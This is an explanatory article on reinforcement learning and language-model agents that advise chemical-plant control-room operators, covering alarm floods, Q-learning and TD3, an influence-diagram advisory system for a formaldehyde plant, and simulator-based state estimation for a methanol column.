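# Reinforcement learning agents that advise control-room operators in process plants

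## What does a control-room operator do, and what could a learning agent add?

Chemical plants, refineries, power stations and water works run mostly under automatic control. A small crew of operators watches the plant on screens in a control room and steps in when the automatic controls fall short. The operators are responsible for the plant during their shift. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which action works best in each situation. Some researchers want such an agent to advise operators. It would suggest an action, such as cutting the feed to a column by a tenth, and the operator would decide whether to carry it out. Goel, Pistikopoulos and colleagues (2019) made an early proposal of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Based Data-Driven Decision Support System*, a conference abstract without results.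 Their system would draw on expert knowledge, past operation and plant information to advise operators when something goes wrong.

### The layers of plant control

Regulatory control is the lowest level of the hierarchy. It consists of automatic feedback loops that each hold one measured value at a target, called the setpoint. For example, a loop on a steam line compares the measured flow with its setpoint and opens the valve a little if the flow is low. Most loops use a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, which bases its correction on the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* (Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka, 2022) points out that even a PID controller relies on a prediction, though a very crude one, that turning the valve down will lower the measured value.

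Loops interfere with one another because the heat or liquid that one loop moves affects others. Many large plants therefore add model predictive control (MPC), a program that uses a mathematical model of the process to calculate moves for several loops together. Above MPC, real-time optimisation chooses the operating targets that make the most economic sense. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026) notes that all these layers depend on the process staying inside its design envelope, the range of conditions for which engineers tuned the loops and fitted the models.

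Outside the envelope, two automatic responses remain. Alarms sound when a measurement crosses a preset limit, and the safety instrumented system, a separate protective system, shuts equipment down when a hard limit is reached. Neither provides a remedy, so the operator has to choose one and carry it out before the protective system trips the plant. For example, the operator has to start the standby pump if a pump fails, and may have to reduce throughput if a heat exchanger fouls.

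Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, simulated a reactor and a distillation column with eight regulatory loops, 22 alarms and 11 protective functions, then ran 20 fault scenarios with nobody intervening. Eighteen ended in a plant stop. No operators took part, so the result indicates how much the automatic layers leave for operators to do, not how well operators do it. In four scenarios the condenser lost cooling, and none of the single corrective actions the researchers evaluated could keep the plant running.

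### Reading a distillation column

An operator might, for example, run a column that separates methanol from water. The column is a tall vessel with a stack of trays, or stages. A reboiler at the bottom boils the liquid, and the vapour becomes richer in methanol as it rises because methanol boils at about 65 °C and water at 100 °C. A condenser at the top turns the vapour back into liquid. Part of that liquid leaves as product, and the rest, called reflux, runs back down the column and cools it.

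The plant's product has to be pure, but measuring purity requires drawing a sample and waiting for the analysis. Temperature readings are available immediately, and at constant pressure they indicate composition. According to Kubosawa and colleagues, operators use the rule that the cooler the top of the column, the purer the methanol there, and the hotter the bottom, the purer the water. So an operator who sees the top stages warming infers that water is moving up the column. If the trend looks likely to spoil the product, the operator changes the reboiler heat or the reflux flow, preferably before the laboratory confirms the problem.

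This is harder than the rule suggests, because conditions inside the column depend on the feed, heating, reflux and weather, both now and earlier in the day. Different causes can also produce similar readings. Heavy rain on the shell cools the column, and a steam meter that reads too high can look much the same, because heat lost through the shell has the same effect on a heat balance as heat that was never supplied. Kubosawa and colleagues add that skilled operators are few and take a long time to train, yet whoever is on shift has to respond adequately.

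### Abnormal situations, transitions and alarm floods

An abnormal situation is a disturbance or fault that takes the plant outside the range its automatic controls were designed for. Some writers, such as Goel and colleagues, use the term for any disturbance that moves the plant away from its normal operating state, including many that a PID loop would correct on its own. The narrower sense is more useful here because it covers only the cases that need a person.

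Alhazmi argues that nobody has automated the handling of abnormal situations because it is structured differently from regulation. Regulation reduces to a feedback law, whose properties engineers can prove. An abnormal situation poses a series of separate problems: noticing the departure, finding its cause from incomplete and possibly contradictory measurements, choosing a correction, and judging when no correction will work. Shutting down is also a poor fallback. A driverless metro train can stop safely, but a chemical plant that shuts down loses production and must then start up again, and process accidents concentrate in start-ups and shutdowns. Alhazmi traces the resulting division of labour to Bainbridge, who observed four decades ago that automation takes over the tasks designers can specify and leaves the rest to the operator.

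Operators also have to manage planned transitions, such as a start-up or a change of product, because MPC is better suited to disturbances close to steady production. During a transition the column passes through many unsteady states, and the same extra steam has a different effect in each. A model fitted around one operating point therefore predicts poorly soon after the plant leaves that point.

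These are also the hours when alarms multiply. One person can analyse and act on roughly ten alarms in ten minutes, and anything above that rate is usually called an alarm flood. On 20 September 2022, a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two employees. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) counted 3,712 alarms at one operating console between 6:50 that morning and 6:49 that evening, or about five a minute (*Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery*, 2024). There were 281 in the worst ten minutes, according to AIHA (2024), the American association of occupational-hygiene professionals.

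A leak early that morning had forced part of the refinery to shut down, and the crude oil tower was unstable for the rest of the day. At 5:41 p.m. an operator trying to relieve an overfull vessel opened a valve that sent naphtha, a light flammable liquid, towards a gas plant that was out of normal service. The naphtha filled a tower there and spilled over into a drum that normally held only fuel gas. Workers outside drained the drum onto the ground, and at 6:46 p.m. the vapour caught fire.

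The most frequent alarm in the last 75 minutes was for high flow from that gas plant to that drum, and at one point it sounded 22 times in a minute. It indicated the source, but CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. The valve stayed open until 7:04 p.m. An operator had also temporarily silenced the two high-level alarms on the overflowing tower, using a standard function for suppressing nuisance alarms.

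The CSB lists the alarm flood as one of several contributing causes, along with missing engineered safeguards and the failure to shut the unit down, and says only that less overloaded operators "might have" found the source in time. The monthly statistics gave little warning. The same console averaged about 5 alarms an hour in January 2022 and 31 in July, when the refinery was starting up after an outage; on the day of the fire it averaged 254. An industry standard asks plants to keep alarm floods below one per cent of the time, measured over at least 30 days. One per cent of a month is about seven hours, so a plant can meet the target even if a flood overwhelms the operators on one shift.

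Before Toledo, the British safety regulator, HSE, reached a similar finding about the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists an excessive number of alarms, which made the operators' response less effective, and a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it open.

### Reinforcement learning on the same column

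An ordinary day at the methanol column can be divided into five-minute steps. At each step the agent receives the state, which consists of the stage temperatures, the flows and the pressure. It returns an action, say a new setpoint for the reflux flow. A reward, which is a single number per step, scores the outcome. The designer writes the reward function, which for the column could be the negative of the gap between actual and target purity, minus a penalty for steam use. The policy is the rule that connects states to actions; strictly, it gives each possible action a probability in each state. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, set up the same problem with costs to minimise instead of rewards to maximise, which only flips the sign.

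The agent does not chase the next reward alone. Training looks for the policy with the largest expected discounted return, the sum

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Discounting keeps the endless sum finite and makes distant rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and five-minute steps, a reward one hour away has a little over half the weight of one that arrives now.

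The Q-value of an action in a given state is the return to expect from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. Q-values obey a consistency rule, the Bellman equation. For the best possible policy it reads

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \,\right].$$

In this equation, the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available in the next state. The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over the possible next states, since the same action does not always have the same result. In a small example by Bloor and colleagues, strong cooling takes a process from medium to low temperature 90% of the time, and in the other 10% a disturbance leaves it at medium.

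An example with invented numbers shows how the equation works. Suppose the top of the column is slightly too warm. Holding everything steady gives a reward of −1 now but leads to a state worth −10 even if the best actions follow. Its Q-value is −1 + 0.95 × (−10) = −10.5. Raising the reflux gives a lower immediate reward, −2, because it takes extra steam and the purity has not yet responded. It leads to a state worth −3, so its Q-value is −2 + 0.95 × (−3) = −4.85. Raising the reflux is therefore the better action, although it looks worse for the first five minutes. An agent that learns Q-values starts with poor guesses and repeatedly corrects each one towards the right-hand side of the equation. The penalty for spoiled product gradually feeds into the Q-values of earlier actions, taken when the spoilage could still have been prevented. Other training methods adjust the policy more directly,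 with the same aim.

The reward has to include everything the agent is meant to optimize. If it leaves out the charge for steam, the learned policy will use steam freely. Kubosawa and colleagues warn that when the reward or the task changes, even on the same plant, the new version is often impossible to train.

### How a policy differs from model predictive control

Like a reinforcement learning agent, MPC looks ahead and optimises a score that the designer wrote. The two differ mainly in when they do the computing. At every control step, an MPC program searches for the sequence of moves with the best score over the next $N$ steps, applies the first move, takes fresh measurements and solves the problem again. A reinforcement learning agent does its optimising beforehand, usually against a simulator. In service, it in effect only looks up what the finished policy prescribes for the current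 state. Kubosawa and colleagues compare the two to ways of playing Go, where MPC reads $N$ moves ahead during the game and a trained policy plays from the experience of many long games. Given the same problem, both should arrive at nearly the same next move.

MPC's horizon is limited because it computes its plans online. A larger $N$ gives better plans but takes longer to compute, and MPC generally leaves out whatever happens after step $N$. Reinforcement learning has no such cut-off, which matters for a column that needs hours to settle at a new purity. But discounting limits this advantage by gradually reducing the weight of later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward four hours away carries less than a tenth of its full weight.

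MPC is more dependable than reinforcement learning. If engineers keep the model linear and the horizon short, the program reliably finds a solution, whereas nobody can promise in advance that training an agent will succeed in a practical amount of time. Bloor and colleagues add that standard reinforcement learning does not in itself guarantee stability, or that a measured value will settle exactly on its setpoint. The common version with constraints respects them only on average, so a temperature could still exceed its limit at times, and they consider this insufficient for most engineering systems.

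Kubosawa and colleagues assign model predictive control (MPC) to problems that a linear model describes well, and reinforcement learning to strongly nonlinear ones, including transitions. Bloor and colleagues describe a design that combines the two. An agent chooses economically favourable schedules, and an MPC layer beneath it enforces the constraints.

### Suggesting, predicting and warning

An agent can suggest an action to the operator, predict what the plant will do, or warn that something is wrong. Kubosawa and colleagues have tried versions of these on a real methanol column that Mitsui Chemicals keeps for training operators rather than for production. The operator enters a target purity for the top product. One agent estimates the column's current internal state by adjusting a simulator until it matches the sensor readings, a second plans the operation by predicting ahead from that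 estimate, and a third corrects the plan as the real column drifts from the prediction. In one experiment, the team sprayed the column with water to imitate heavy rain, and with the corrections the operation still went adequately to plan.

The warning requires little work beyond the state estimate. One of the quantities the first agent adjusts is the rate at which the column loses heat to the air. Rain can make that rate jump, but a jump on a dry day gives the operator reason to suspect the equipment.

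It helps to consider an agent's predictions, suggestions and warnings separately, because an operator checks them in different ways. A prediction is the easiest to check, because the operator can wait and compare it with what happens. Once the operator has acted on a suggestion, nobody sees what the alternative would have done. A false warning takes up attention, which the control room at Toledo had run out of. The operators there had a correct alarm about the flow that mattered, but they did not connect it to the valve, and an agent that only added another message to the screen would not have helped them do so.

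These agents can run in advisory mode, where the agent only makes suggestions and the operator carries out every action, or in closed loop, where the agent's actions go to the plant without a person approving each one. The regulatory loops underneath run automatically in both modes, so accepting a suggestion often just means typing in a new setpoint. There are also graded arrangements between the two modes. Alhazmi's own system runs in closed loop, but it uses a language model instead of a reinforcement learning agent. Software, rather than an operator, checks each proposed action before it takes effect. On a simulated plant, the system kept the process within its hard limits in all 39 test runs, while basic regulatory control alone failed in 15.

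Here, "human in the loop" means a person who decides what to do with the agent's suggestions while the plant is running. Machine-learning researchers often use the phrase for people who label examples or rank a model's outputs during training. Those people help shape the program, but their work is largely over before anyone uses it. An operator's past decisions may also be used as training data, but supplying data doesn't give the operator any say over what happens in the plant during operation.

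## How does an agent get from a fault to a suggested action?

Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) built an advisory system for a simulated formaldehyde plant. Their paper, *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, explains each step from a fault to the advice on the screen. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same system and gives more detail about the screen. The system combines a dynamic influence diagram with a reinforcement learning agent. The diagram, a probabilistic model that links causes, decisions and costs over successive time steps, identifies the fault and ranks the possible actions. If an action needs an exact number, such as a flow, the agent supplies it. The operator carries out every action.

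The simulated plant makes 10,000 kg of formaldehyde solution an hour by reacting methanol with air. The clearest example is its methanol tank, where nitrogen keeps the pressure up while a pump draws methanol out. If the nitrogen flow drops, the pressure falls, and the tank can collapse inwards or let in air, which forms a flammable mixture with the methanol. Too much nitrogen could burst the tank.

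### Finding the fault

The diagram consists of nodes and arrows. A node stands for a variable, such as the tank pressure or the state of a valve, and an arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Each node that stands for an uncertain quantity has a table with the probability of each of its states, given the states of the nodes that feed into it. For the tank, most of these tables come from physics. The pressure follows the ideal gas law:

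$$P = \frac{M \times 8314 \times 298}{28 \times V}$$

Here $M$ is the mass of nitrogen in kilograms, $V$ the gas volume in cubic metres, 298 the temperature in kelvin (25 °C) and 28 the molar mass of nitrogen. With 1.15 kg of nitrogen per cubic metre, the pressure is about 101,760 pascals, which is within the model's safe range of 101,200 to 102,600. If the tank loses 5% of its nitrogen, the pressure drops to about 96,700 pascals, just under the 96,800 threshold below which an accident is certain in the model.

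A table can hold only a limited number of states, so the researchers divided each variable into intervals. They then generated 25 values within each interval of mass and volume, calculated the resulting pressures, and used the fraction that fell in each pressure interval as that interval's probability in the table.

To detect a fault, the system looks for readings that do not belong together. If $\varepsilon_1$ to $\varepsilon_n$ are the readings, the measure of conflict is

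$$\text{conf}(\varepsilon) = \log \frac{P(\varepsilon_1) \times \dots \times P(\varepsilon_n)}{P(\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_n)}.$$

The numerator is how often the readings would coincide if they were unrelated, and the denominator is how often they would coincide according to the model. A positive result means that the combination is rarer under the model than it would be by chance, and the system flags it.

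As an example with invented numbers, suppose the tank's nitrogen controller is on automatic 95% of the time and the flow is low 3% of the time, mostly when an operator has set it low by hand. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide 2.85% of the time. In the model, they coincide only 0.2% of the time, because the automatic controller normally keeps the flow up. The ratio of 2.85% to 0.2% is about 14, and its natural logarithm is about 2.7, so there is a conflict.

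The system then tests faults that might explain the conflict. Suppose the control valve is broken 0.2% of the time, and that when it is broken, there is a 90% chance of seeing a low flow while the controller is on automatic. Adding "the valve is broken" to the readings lowers the measure to about −3.5, so the conflict disappears. The readings also raise the probability of a broken valve from 0.2% to 90%, and the system reports this fault to the operator.

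This method can identify only the faults that someone has put into the diagram. An unlisted fault may well produce a conflict, but then either no listed fault removes the conflict or the wrong one does.

### Ranking the possible actions

Once the system has identified a fault, it projects the plant's state ten minutes ahead in one-minute steps. The first step uses the measured pressure, and each later step uses the pressure predicted by the step before it. The projection assumes that the operator makes the best available decision at every step, so it can be too optimistic if the operator is busy with something else for the first three minutes.

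The diagram assigns a cost to each outcome, such as roughly one million dollars for a tank explosion. It ranks the actions by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' values weighted by their probabilities:

$$EU(a) = \sum_h U(a,h)\,P(h \mid \varepsilon).$$

In this formula, $a$ is an action, $h$ is a possible outcome, $U(a,h)$ is the value of that outcome after that action, and $P(h \mid \varepsilon)$ is the probability of the outcome given the evidence $\varepsilon$. This probability depends on the action, although $a$ does not appear in it, because the system enters each candidate action into the diagram as evidence, together with the measurements.

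Suppose, again with invented probabilities, that a collapse and a burst would each cost a million dollars and that no other outcome costs anything.

| Action | Chance of collapse | Chance of burst | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave on automatic | 20% | 0% | −$200,000 |
| Manual, 0 to 4 m³/h | 5% | 0% | −$50,000 |
| Manual, 4 to 7 m³/h | 0.4% | 0.1% | −$5,000 |
| Manual, 7 to 10 m³/h | 0.1% | 3% | −$31,000 |

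The third action has the highest expected utility, so the program suggests it. In the actual system, the program goes through the decisions (automatic or manual, main or backup nitrogen supply, flow, pump power) one by one in this way and lists only those where the best choice differs from the default. The advice is therefore much shorter than the plant's written procedure, which takes the operator through troubleshooting, control and evaluation. In an earlier conference paper on the system, *Dynamic Influence Diagram-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework and Application for Decision Support*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2023) add a rule that when several faults occur at once, the program picks the procedure with the highest expected utility.

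### Why the system needs a reinforcement learning agent

The diagram works with intervals, so it can recommend "4 to 7 m³/h" but nothing more exact. Narrower intervals would make the recommendation more precise, but they quickly enlarge the tables. Going from ten to twenty intervals each for mass, volume and pressure increases the pressure table from 1,000 entries to 8,000. Each further cause multiplies the size again, and the program has to work through the tables for ten time steps.

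The agent doesn't have this problem because it outputs a continuous number. It uses an algorithm called TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), which trains two kinds of neural network. The actor takes the state and returns an action, here a setpoint, and the critic estimates the Q-value of that action. Training shifts the actor's output towards actions with higher estimated Q-values. The agent therefore doesn't have to compare every possible flow, which would be impossible for a continuous quantity.

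A single critic tends to become too optimistic. Some of its estimates are too high by chance, and the actor is drawn to exactly those actions. TD3 therefore trains two critics and learns from the lower estimate. The target for both is

$$y = r + \gamma\,(1-d)\,\min(Q_1, Q_2),$$

where $r$ and $\gamma$ are again the reward and the discount factor, and $d$ equals 1 if the run has ended and 0 otherwise. For example, if the reward is −1, the discount factor 0.95 and the two estimates for the next state −4 and −5, the target is −1 + 0.95 × (−5) = −5.75. The word "delayed" in the name refers to the actor, which TD3 updates less often than the critics so that their estimates can settle first.

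The agent's state contains the current and previous measurements along with the actions an expert took just before them. The earlier values help because one snapshot doesn't reveal everything about the plant's condition. The reward is the negative of the total gap between the measured values and their setpoints:

$$r = -\sum_i |y_i - y_{i,\text{sp}}|$$

The diagram accounts for the cost of accidents, whereas the agent is rewarded for bringing the measurements back to their targets. An agent with this reward could favour a high nitrogen flow simply because it restores the pressure sooner.

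The researchers trained each agent on the simulator for a single task. One sets the nitrogen flow, another the pump power, and a third the temperature of the reactor's cooling water. An agent becomes active only when the diagram detects the abnormality it was trained for. This makes learning easier because the agent doesn't have to learn to control the whole plant, but the agent stays inactive if the diagram misses the fault.

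### Checking the agent's number

Neural networks are hard to inspect, so the system checks the agent's suggested setpoint against the diagram's interval before showing it. The operator sees the setpoint if it lies inside the interval, and otherwise sees only the interval. Abbas and colleagues describe this check as an additional safety barrier. They call the interval a confidence interval, which is misleading because it is the range of setpoints with the highest expected utility and has no statistical margin of error.

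In the first test scenario, the automatic control of the nitrogen flow fails. The flow is low although the controller is on automatic, and the diagram shows the control valve as the source of this conflict. The best action is to switch to manual and set the flow between 4 and 7 m³/h. This is above the normal flow of just under 4, presumably to replace the nitrogen that the tank has lost. The agent returns 5.6, which is within the range, so the suggestion uses that value.

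If the agent had returned 7.8, the operator would have seen the same fault and the same instruction to switch to manual, followed by "4 to 7 m³/h". The operator would then have had to pick a value, perhaps 5 or 6. The suggestion would not have included the agent's value of 7.8.

Hiding a disagreement between the agent and the diagram from the operator may be a mistake. The agent learned from a simulator that calculates continuous values, while the diagram uses coarse intervals, so a disagreement could mean that the diagram is wrong. An operator who knew about it might check the pressure trend more carefully before acting. But an operator facing an alarm flood may not have time to judge between two models, and Mietkiewicz and colleagues warn against putting too much information on the screen. A reasonable compromise would be to record every rejected value for engineers to review afterwards.

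### What the operator sees

The suggestion appears on a support panel with four parts. The alarm list is at the upper left, the written procedures at the upper right and a graph of production at the lower left. The suggestion box, at the lower right, shows the fault, its possible consequences and the recommended actions. According to Abbas and colleagues, the box can show the cause of a predicted failure before an alarm sounds.

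An operator who agrees with the suggestion first presses an acknowledge button. This has no effect on the plant, so the operator still has to open the tank display, switch the controller to manual and set the flow. If the suggestion changes, the button blinks.

In the second scenario, the main nitrogen supply fails, but the readings at first look the same as in the first scenario, so the diagram identifies the control valve as the fault. When the system evaluates again ten seconds later, the conflict is still there, and the diagram now identifies the supply as the fault and recommends switching to the backup. An operator who acted before then would have treated the wrong fault, although switching to manual would probably have done little harm.

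The backup takes two minutes to start, and the nitrogen flow stays between 0 and 1.5 m³/h in the meantime. The system therefore also suggests reducing the pump power so the pressure falls more slowly. The diagram gives a range for the power, and the second agent chooses a value within it. Once the pressure has recovered, the system suggests switching the pump back to automatic.

In the third scenario, a temperature controller fails in the heat recovery section. The system first advises the operator to manually control the flow of cooling water to the absorber, the vessel where the product dissolves in water. When this doesn't work, it suggests "call supervisor" instead, and the supervisor sends someone to the equipment. Meanwhile, the operator has to keep the reactor from overheating, and the third agent supplies a cooling-water temperature if the reactor drifts. The system can therefore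 also direct the operator to someone outside the control room, but only because its designers anticipated this failure.

### How much the agent contributes

The diagram determines most of the suggested action. In the first scenario, it identifies the fault, selects manual control and narrows the flow to 4 to 7 m³/h. The agent only picks a value in that range, and its choice of 5.6 is close to the midpoint, 5.5. Always suggesting the midpoint would have given nearly the same advice without reinforcement learning. The agent may matter more for pump power or reactor temperature, but Mietkiewicz and colleagues give no example where its value differs clearly from the midpoint.

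The trial, whose participants were mostly students, also can't show whether the exact number helped. One group had the complete suggestion box and the other had none, so any benefit could have come entirely from the diagram. A third group that saw only the intervals would have shown the number's effect.

The check also depends on the diagram. In the invented example above, the best interval changes if a burst costs $100,000 instead of $1 million. The expected utility of 4 to 7 m³/h becomes −$4,100 and that of 7 to 10 m³/h becomes −$4,000. The system would then reject 5.6 and show 7.8, even though nothing about the tank has changed. Whoever enters the costs therefore also decides which of the agent's values pass the check.

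The agent and the diagram are also not fully independent, because the diagram's equations and the simulator used to train the agents are both based on the same earlier model of the plant. If that model is wrong about how quickly the tank loses nitrogen, the agent and the diagram can both be wrong in the same direction, and the check will pass a wrong value. The check is better suited to catching mistakes from the agent's training, such as an erratic output in a state that rarely came up in training.

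Errors are also easy to make when building the diagram. The 2024 paper gives an implausible temperature of 298 degrees Celsius and lists the molar mass of methanol as 28, which is the value for nitrogen. It also links very low pressure to an explosion in one passage, although elsewhere it correctly says that low pressure causes an implosion. The numbers in the formula are right, and there is no sign that these mistakes affected the software. But someone adapting the model to a real tank would have to find every such mistake, since the operator sees only the final suggestion.

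Building the diagram also takes a lot of work. The researchers judged it infeasible to model the entire process in their project, so for the third scenario they built a small model that covers only that failure. They expect a more general model to be quicker to build but to give vaguer advice. They also say the probabilities not derived from physical equations still need careful revision. The model and its code are public, but the simulator isn't, which makes it hard for others to test the system on new faults. Two of the researchers worked for Hugin Expert, the company whose software runs the diagram.

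### Tuning a recipe that operators can read

Another way to use expert knowledge is to restrict the agent from the start instead of checking its output afterwards. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (Brandner and Lucia, 2025) does this for batch production, where a plant fills a reactor, runs the reaction and empties it again. Operators usually follow a recipe. A simple recipe for a tank might be to start the feed pump at a certain rate, wait until the level reaches a certain height, stop the pump for a certain time, then open the outlet. Experts write the steps and also choose the numbers, often by trial and error.

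Brandner and Lucia keep the recipe's steps and let an agent choose the numbers. Their simulated polymer reactor follows a recipe with three phases and 14 numbers, including how quickly to increase the feed, which reactor temperature to aim for and how strongly the PID controllers should react. The agent sees the reactor's state, the numbers chosen so far and the current step, then returns the next number. Each phase runs once all its numbers are set. The agent therefore makes 14 choices per batch, while an agent that controls the feed and cooling directly makes several hundred.

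The researchers trained 288 agents to control the reactor directly, and only 58 completed all 50 test batches within five hours each. The best of these broke a limit in 1.54% of the states it passed through and was slower on average than a manually tuned recipe. Three agents that instead tuned the recipe, each with a different objective, beat the manual recipe by more than an hour on average and broke no limits in the test batches. Model predictive control was faster still, but it had an exact model of the reactor, which a real plant wouldn't have.

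Fifty batches without a violation are encouraging but don't prove that the recipes are safe, because the result is still statistically compatible with a violation in about 6% of batches. The hour gained is measured against a recipe that the researchers tuned themselves, and an experienced plant operator might have tuned a better one.

The main advantage for operators is that a recipe describes what will happen next. They could read "raise the feed at this rate until the total mass reaches this value" and judge the whole phase before it starts. A suggestion of 5.6 m³/h contains no information about later steps. But Brandner and Lucia did not test the recipes with operators, and their agent's numbers go straight to the simulated reactor. Their method is also for normal production, so someone would first have to write a recovery recipe for a fault, which is much the same work as putting the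 fault into an influence diagram.

### Language models that propose or judge actions

Several systems from 2026 use large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, to propose a remedy. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) connect language models to a database of plant knowledge that covers equipment, operating limits and known faults. One model plans a recovery and another turns it into commands or setpoints. A simulation then tests the proposal, and fixed rules check it against the plant's limits and interlocks, which automatically block dangerous combinations of actions. If the proposal fails, the language model receives the reason and tries again. If it finds nothing acceptable in time, a conventional safety system takes over. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same cycle with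 a fixed number of attempts.

This cycle makes better use of a rejection than the formaldehyde system does. A TD3 agent always returns the same number for the same state, so querying it again is pointless, whereas a language model can use the reason for the rejection to generate a different action. However, the systems that use this cycle run in closed loop, applying approved actions directly to the plant. In advisory mode, the operator would have to wait while the cycle repeats. So far, Vyas and colleagues have tested their system only in simulation, on a mixing unit and a stirred reactor.

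Experiments with OperAItor by Vyas and Mercangöz, using 20 simulated fault scenarios, suggest that having a second language model judge the proposal can backfire, although it is simpler because it needs no simulator or hand-written rules. They compared a language-model judge with a simulation of the consequences, with fixed rules, and with no check beyond whether the plant could execute the command. The rules tested whether the evidence supported the action, whether the agent had the authority to take it, and whether the action complied with the operating procedures.

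The difference was clearest with the smallest language model, Llama 3.2 3B. Of the 20 scenarios, 13 ended in a plant stop without a check, 7 with fixed rules, and 15 with a language-model judge. The rules nearly halved the number of stops. The judge did not help, though the increase from 13 to 15 could be chance. The three other language models did better, with 5 to 8 stops when they had a check, compared with 18 when no agent intervened.

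These results favour fixed checks like those in the formaldehyde system, at least for weak language models. But the simulation used to test proposals was an exact copy of the simulated plant, so its predictions were better than they would be in practice. The check was not tested with an imperfect model, and neither was the diagram. Checks are also difficult to compare across plants because every group uses its own format. *ADMITBench* (2026) proposes a common format but demonstrates it in only two profiles.

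Language models might instead help with the laborious work of getting expert knowledge into the system. *LLM-Guided Contextual Action Evaluation for Operational Decisions in Industrial Processes* (Zong, Jia and He, 2026) proposes a method in which a language model reads the plant's manuals before training begins. It extracts short statements about what each action affects, in which direction and after what delay. For the methanol column, one statement might be that more reflux lowers the top temperature within minutes. Engineers can inspect these statements and remove wrong ones. The reinforcement learning agent then uses them to evaluate actions, weighting each statement according to how the plant has recently responded.

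The language model is not used after training begins, so it doesn't slow the agent down and is not used to evaluate its actions. Zong and colleagues do not claim that the method keeps the plant safe, and a plant would still need a separate check like the interval. They also report no experiments. They say it would count against their idea if the agent learned just as well with the statements shuffled, so that actions no longer matched their effects, because the manuals would then have contributed nothing.

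## How does an agent predict what will happen and warn that something is wrong?

The formaldehyde system predicts the state of the methanol tank ten minutes ahead from a pressure that a sensor measures directly. A distillation column is harder to predict because much of its current state is unmeasured, including the vapour composition at each stage, the feed purity and the rate at which the shell loses heat. If a forecast starts from the wrong feed purity, even a perfect model of the column will give a wrong prediction for an hour ahead.

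Kubosawa and colleagues, at a joint laboratory of the electronics company NEC and the Japanese research institute AIST, designed their guidance system for the methanol column to address this problem. The first of its three agents supplies the missing state.

### Matching a simulator to the plant

A dynamic simulator calculates from physical laws how a plant changes over time. It runs alongside the real column and receives the same control inputs. If the simulated temperatures and flows drift from the measured ones, the first agent adjusts the simulator's parameters until the values match. Engineers can then use the simulator to estimate quantities that aren't measured. They call this arrangement a state observer, and a quantity estimated this way a soft sensor.

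The idea doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Yokogawa, which makes control systems, describes a simulator that runs online in this way in its report *Utilization of Tracking Simulator and its Application to the Future Plant Operation*. In earlier versions, PID controllers adjusted the parameters. Kubosawa and colleagues use reinforcement learning because adjustments take time to show their effects. If the agent lowers the simulated feed purity, the stage temperatures respond over several steps, so the current mismatch partly reflects earlier adjustments. An agent trained on the discounted return learns to account for these delayed effects.

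On the methanol column, the agent sets three parameters every five minutes: the feed purity and the heat-loss coefficients of the upper and lower parts of the column. Its reward is the negative of the weighted mismatch,

$$r = -\sum_i w_i\,|\hat{s}_i - s_i|,$$

where $\hat{s}_i$ is the simulated value for sensor $i$, $s_i$ the measured value and $w_i$ the sensor's weight. The training program can set the weights automatically. It calculates each sensor's average share of the total squared mismatch, subtracts that share from 1, and scales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the top, middle and bottom thermometers account for 10%, 70% and 20% of the mismatch. Subtracting from 1 gives 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8, and the weights become 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40.

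The agent therefore learns to match the thermometers at the two ends of the column first, because the temperature there is close to the boiling point of methanol or water. The middle stages are harder to match because their temperature depends on the local composition. The weighting also keeps a faulty thermometer from dominating the training, but it could hide a fault in the simulator. If the simulator leaves out something that affects the middle temperatures, the agent learns to give little weight to the readings that would have revealed the omission.

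The agent also can't estimate every unknown at once. For example, it can't tell an error in the steam meter from a change in heat loss, because the two look alike in the readings. Kubosawa and colleagues restrict the agent to parameters whose effects it can tell apart, so someone has to assume in advance that the steam meter is right. If the meter is wrong, the agent will attribute the error to heat loss, and the simulator will still match the column's readings.

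### How accurate the estimates were

Kubosawa and colleagues compared three ways of estimating feed purity. They trained one agent on 200 simulated days of operation and another on 50 simulated days plus 25 days of records from the real column. For the third method, they used supervised learning on the 200 simulated days to train a neural network to calculate the parameters directly from the sensor readings. The table gives the square root of each mean squared error, so the errors are in percentage points of purity.

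| | Agent, simulated data | Agent, simulated and real data | Supervised learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed purity, five simulated days | 3.5 | 3.1 | 9.1 |
| Feed purity, one real day | 2.0 | 1.5 | 17.3 |
| Top product purity, one real day | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.1 |

None of the test days were in the training data. When the feed purity dropped sharply on the real column, the second agent's estimate followed within about five minutes, or one step. In an earlier test with water sprayed on the column, the estimated heat loss also began to change after about five minutes. A laboratory analysis would have taken longer and would not have measured the heat loss.

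However, the results from the real column are based on one day and a few laboratory samples. Both agents' estimates fluctuated widely at first because the simulator started from an unknown state. Kubosawa and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates happened to be close to the true value when the early samples were taken, so the errors for the real day look smaller than they should. The fluctuations matter less on a plant that runs for months, but an operator would be better off ignoring the estimates soon after a start-up.

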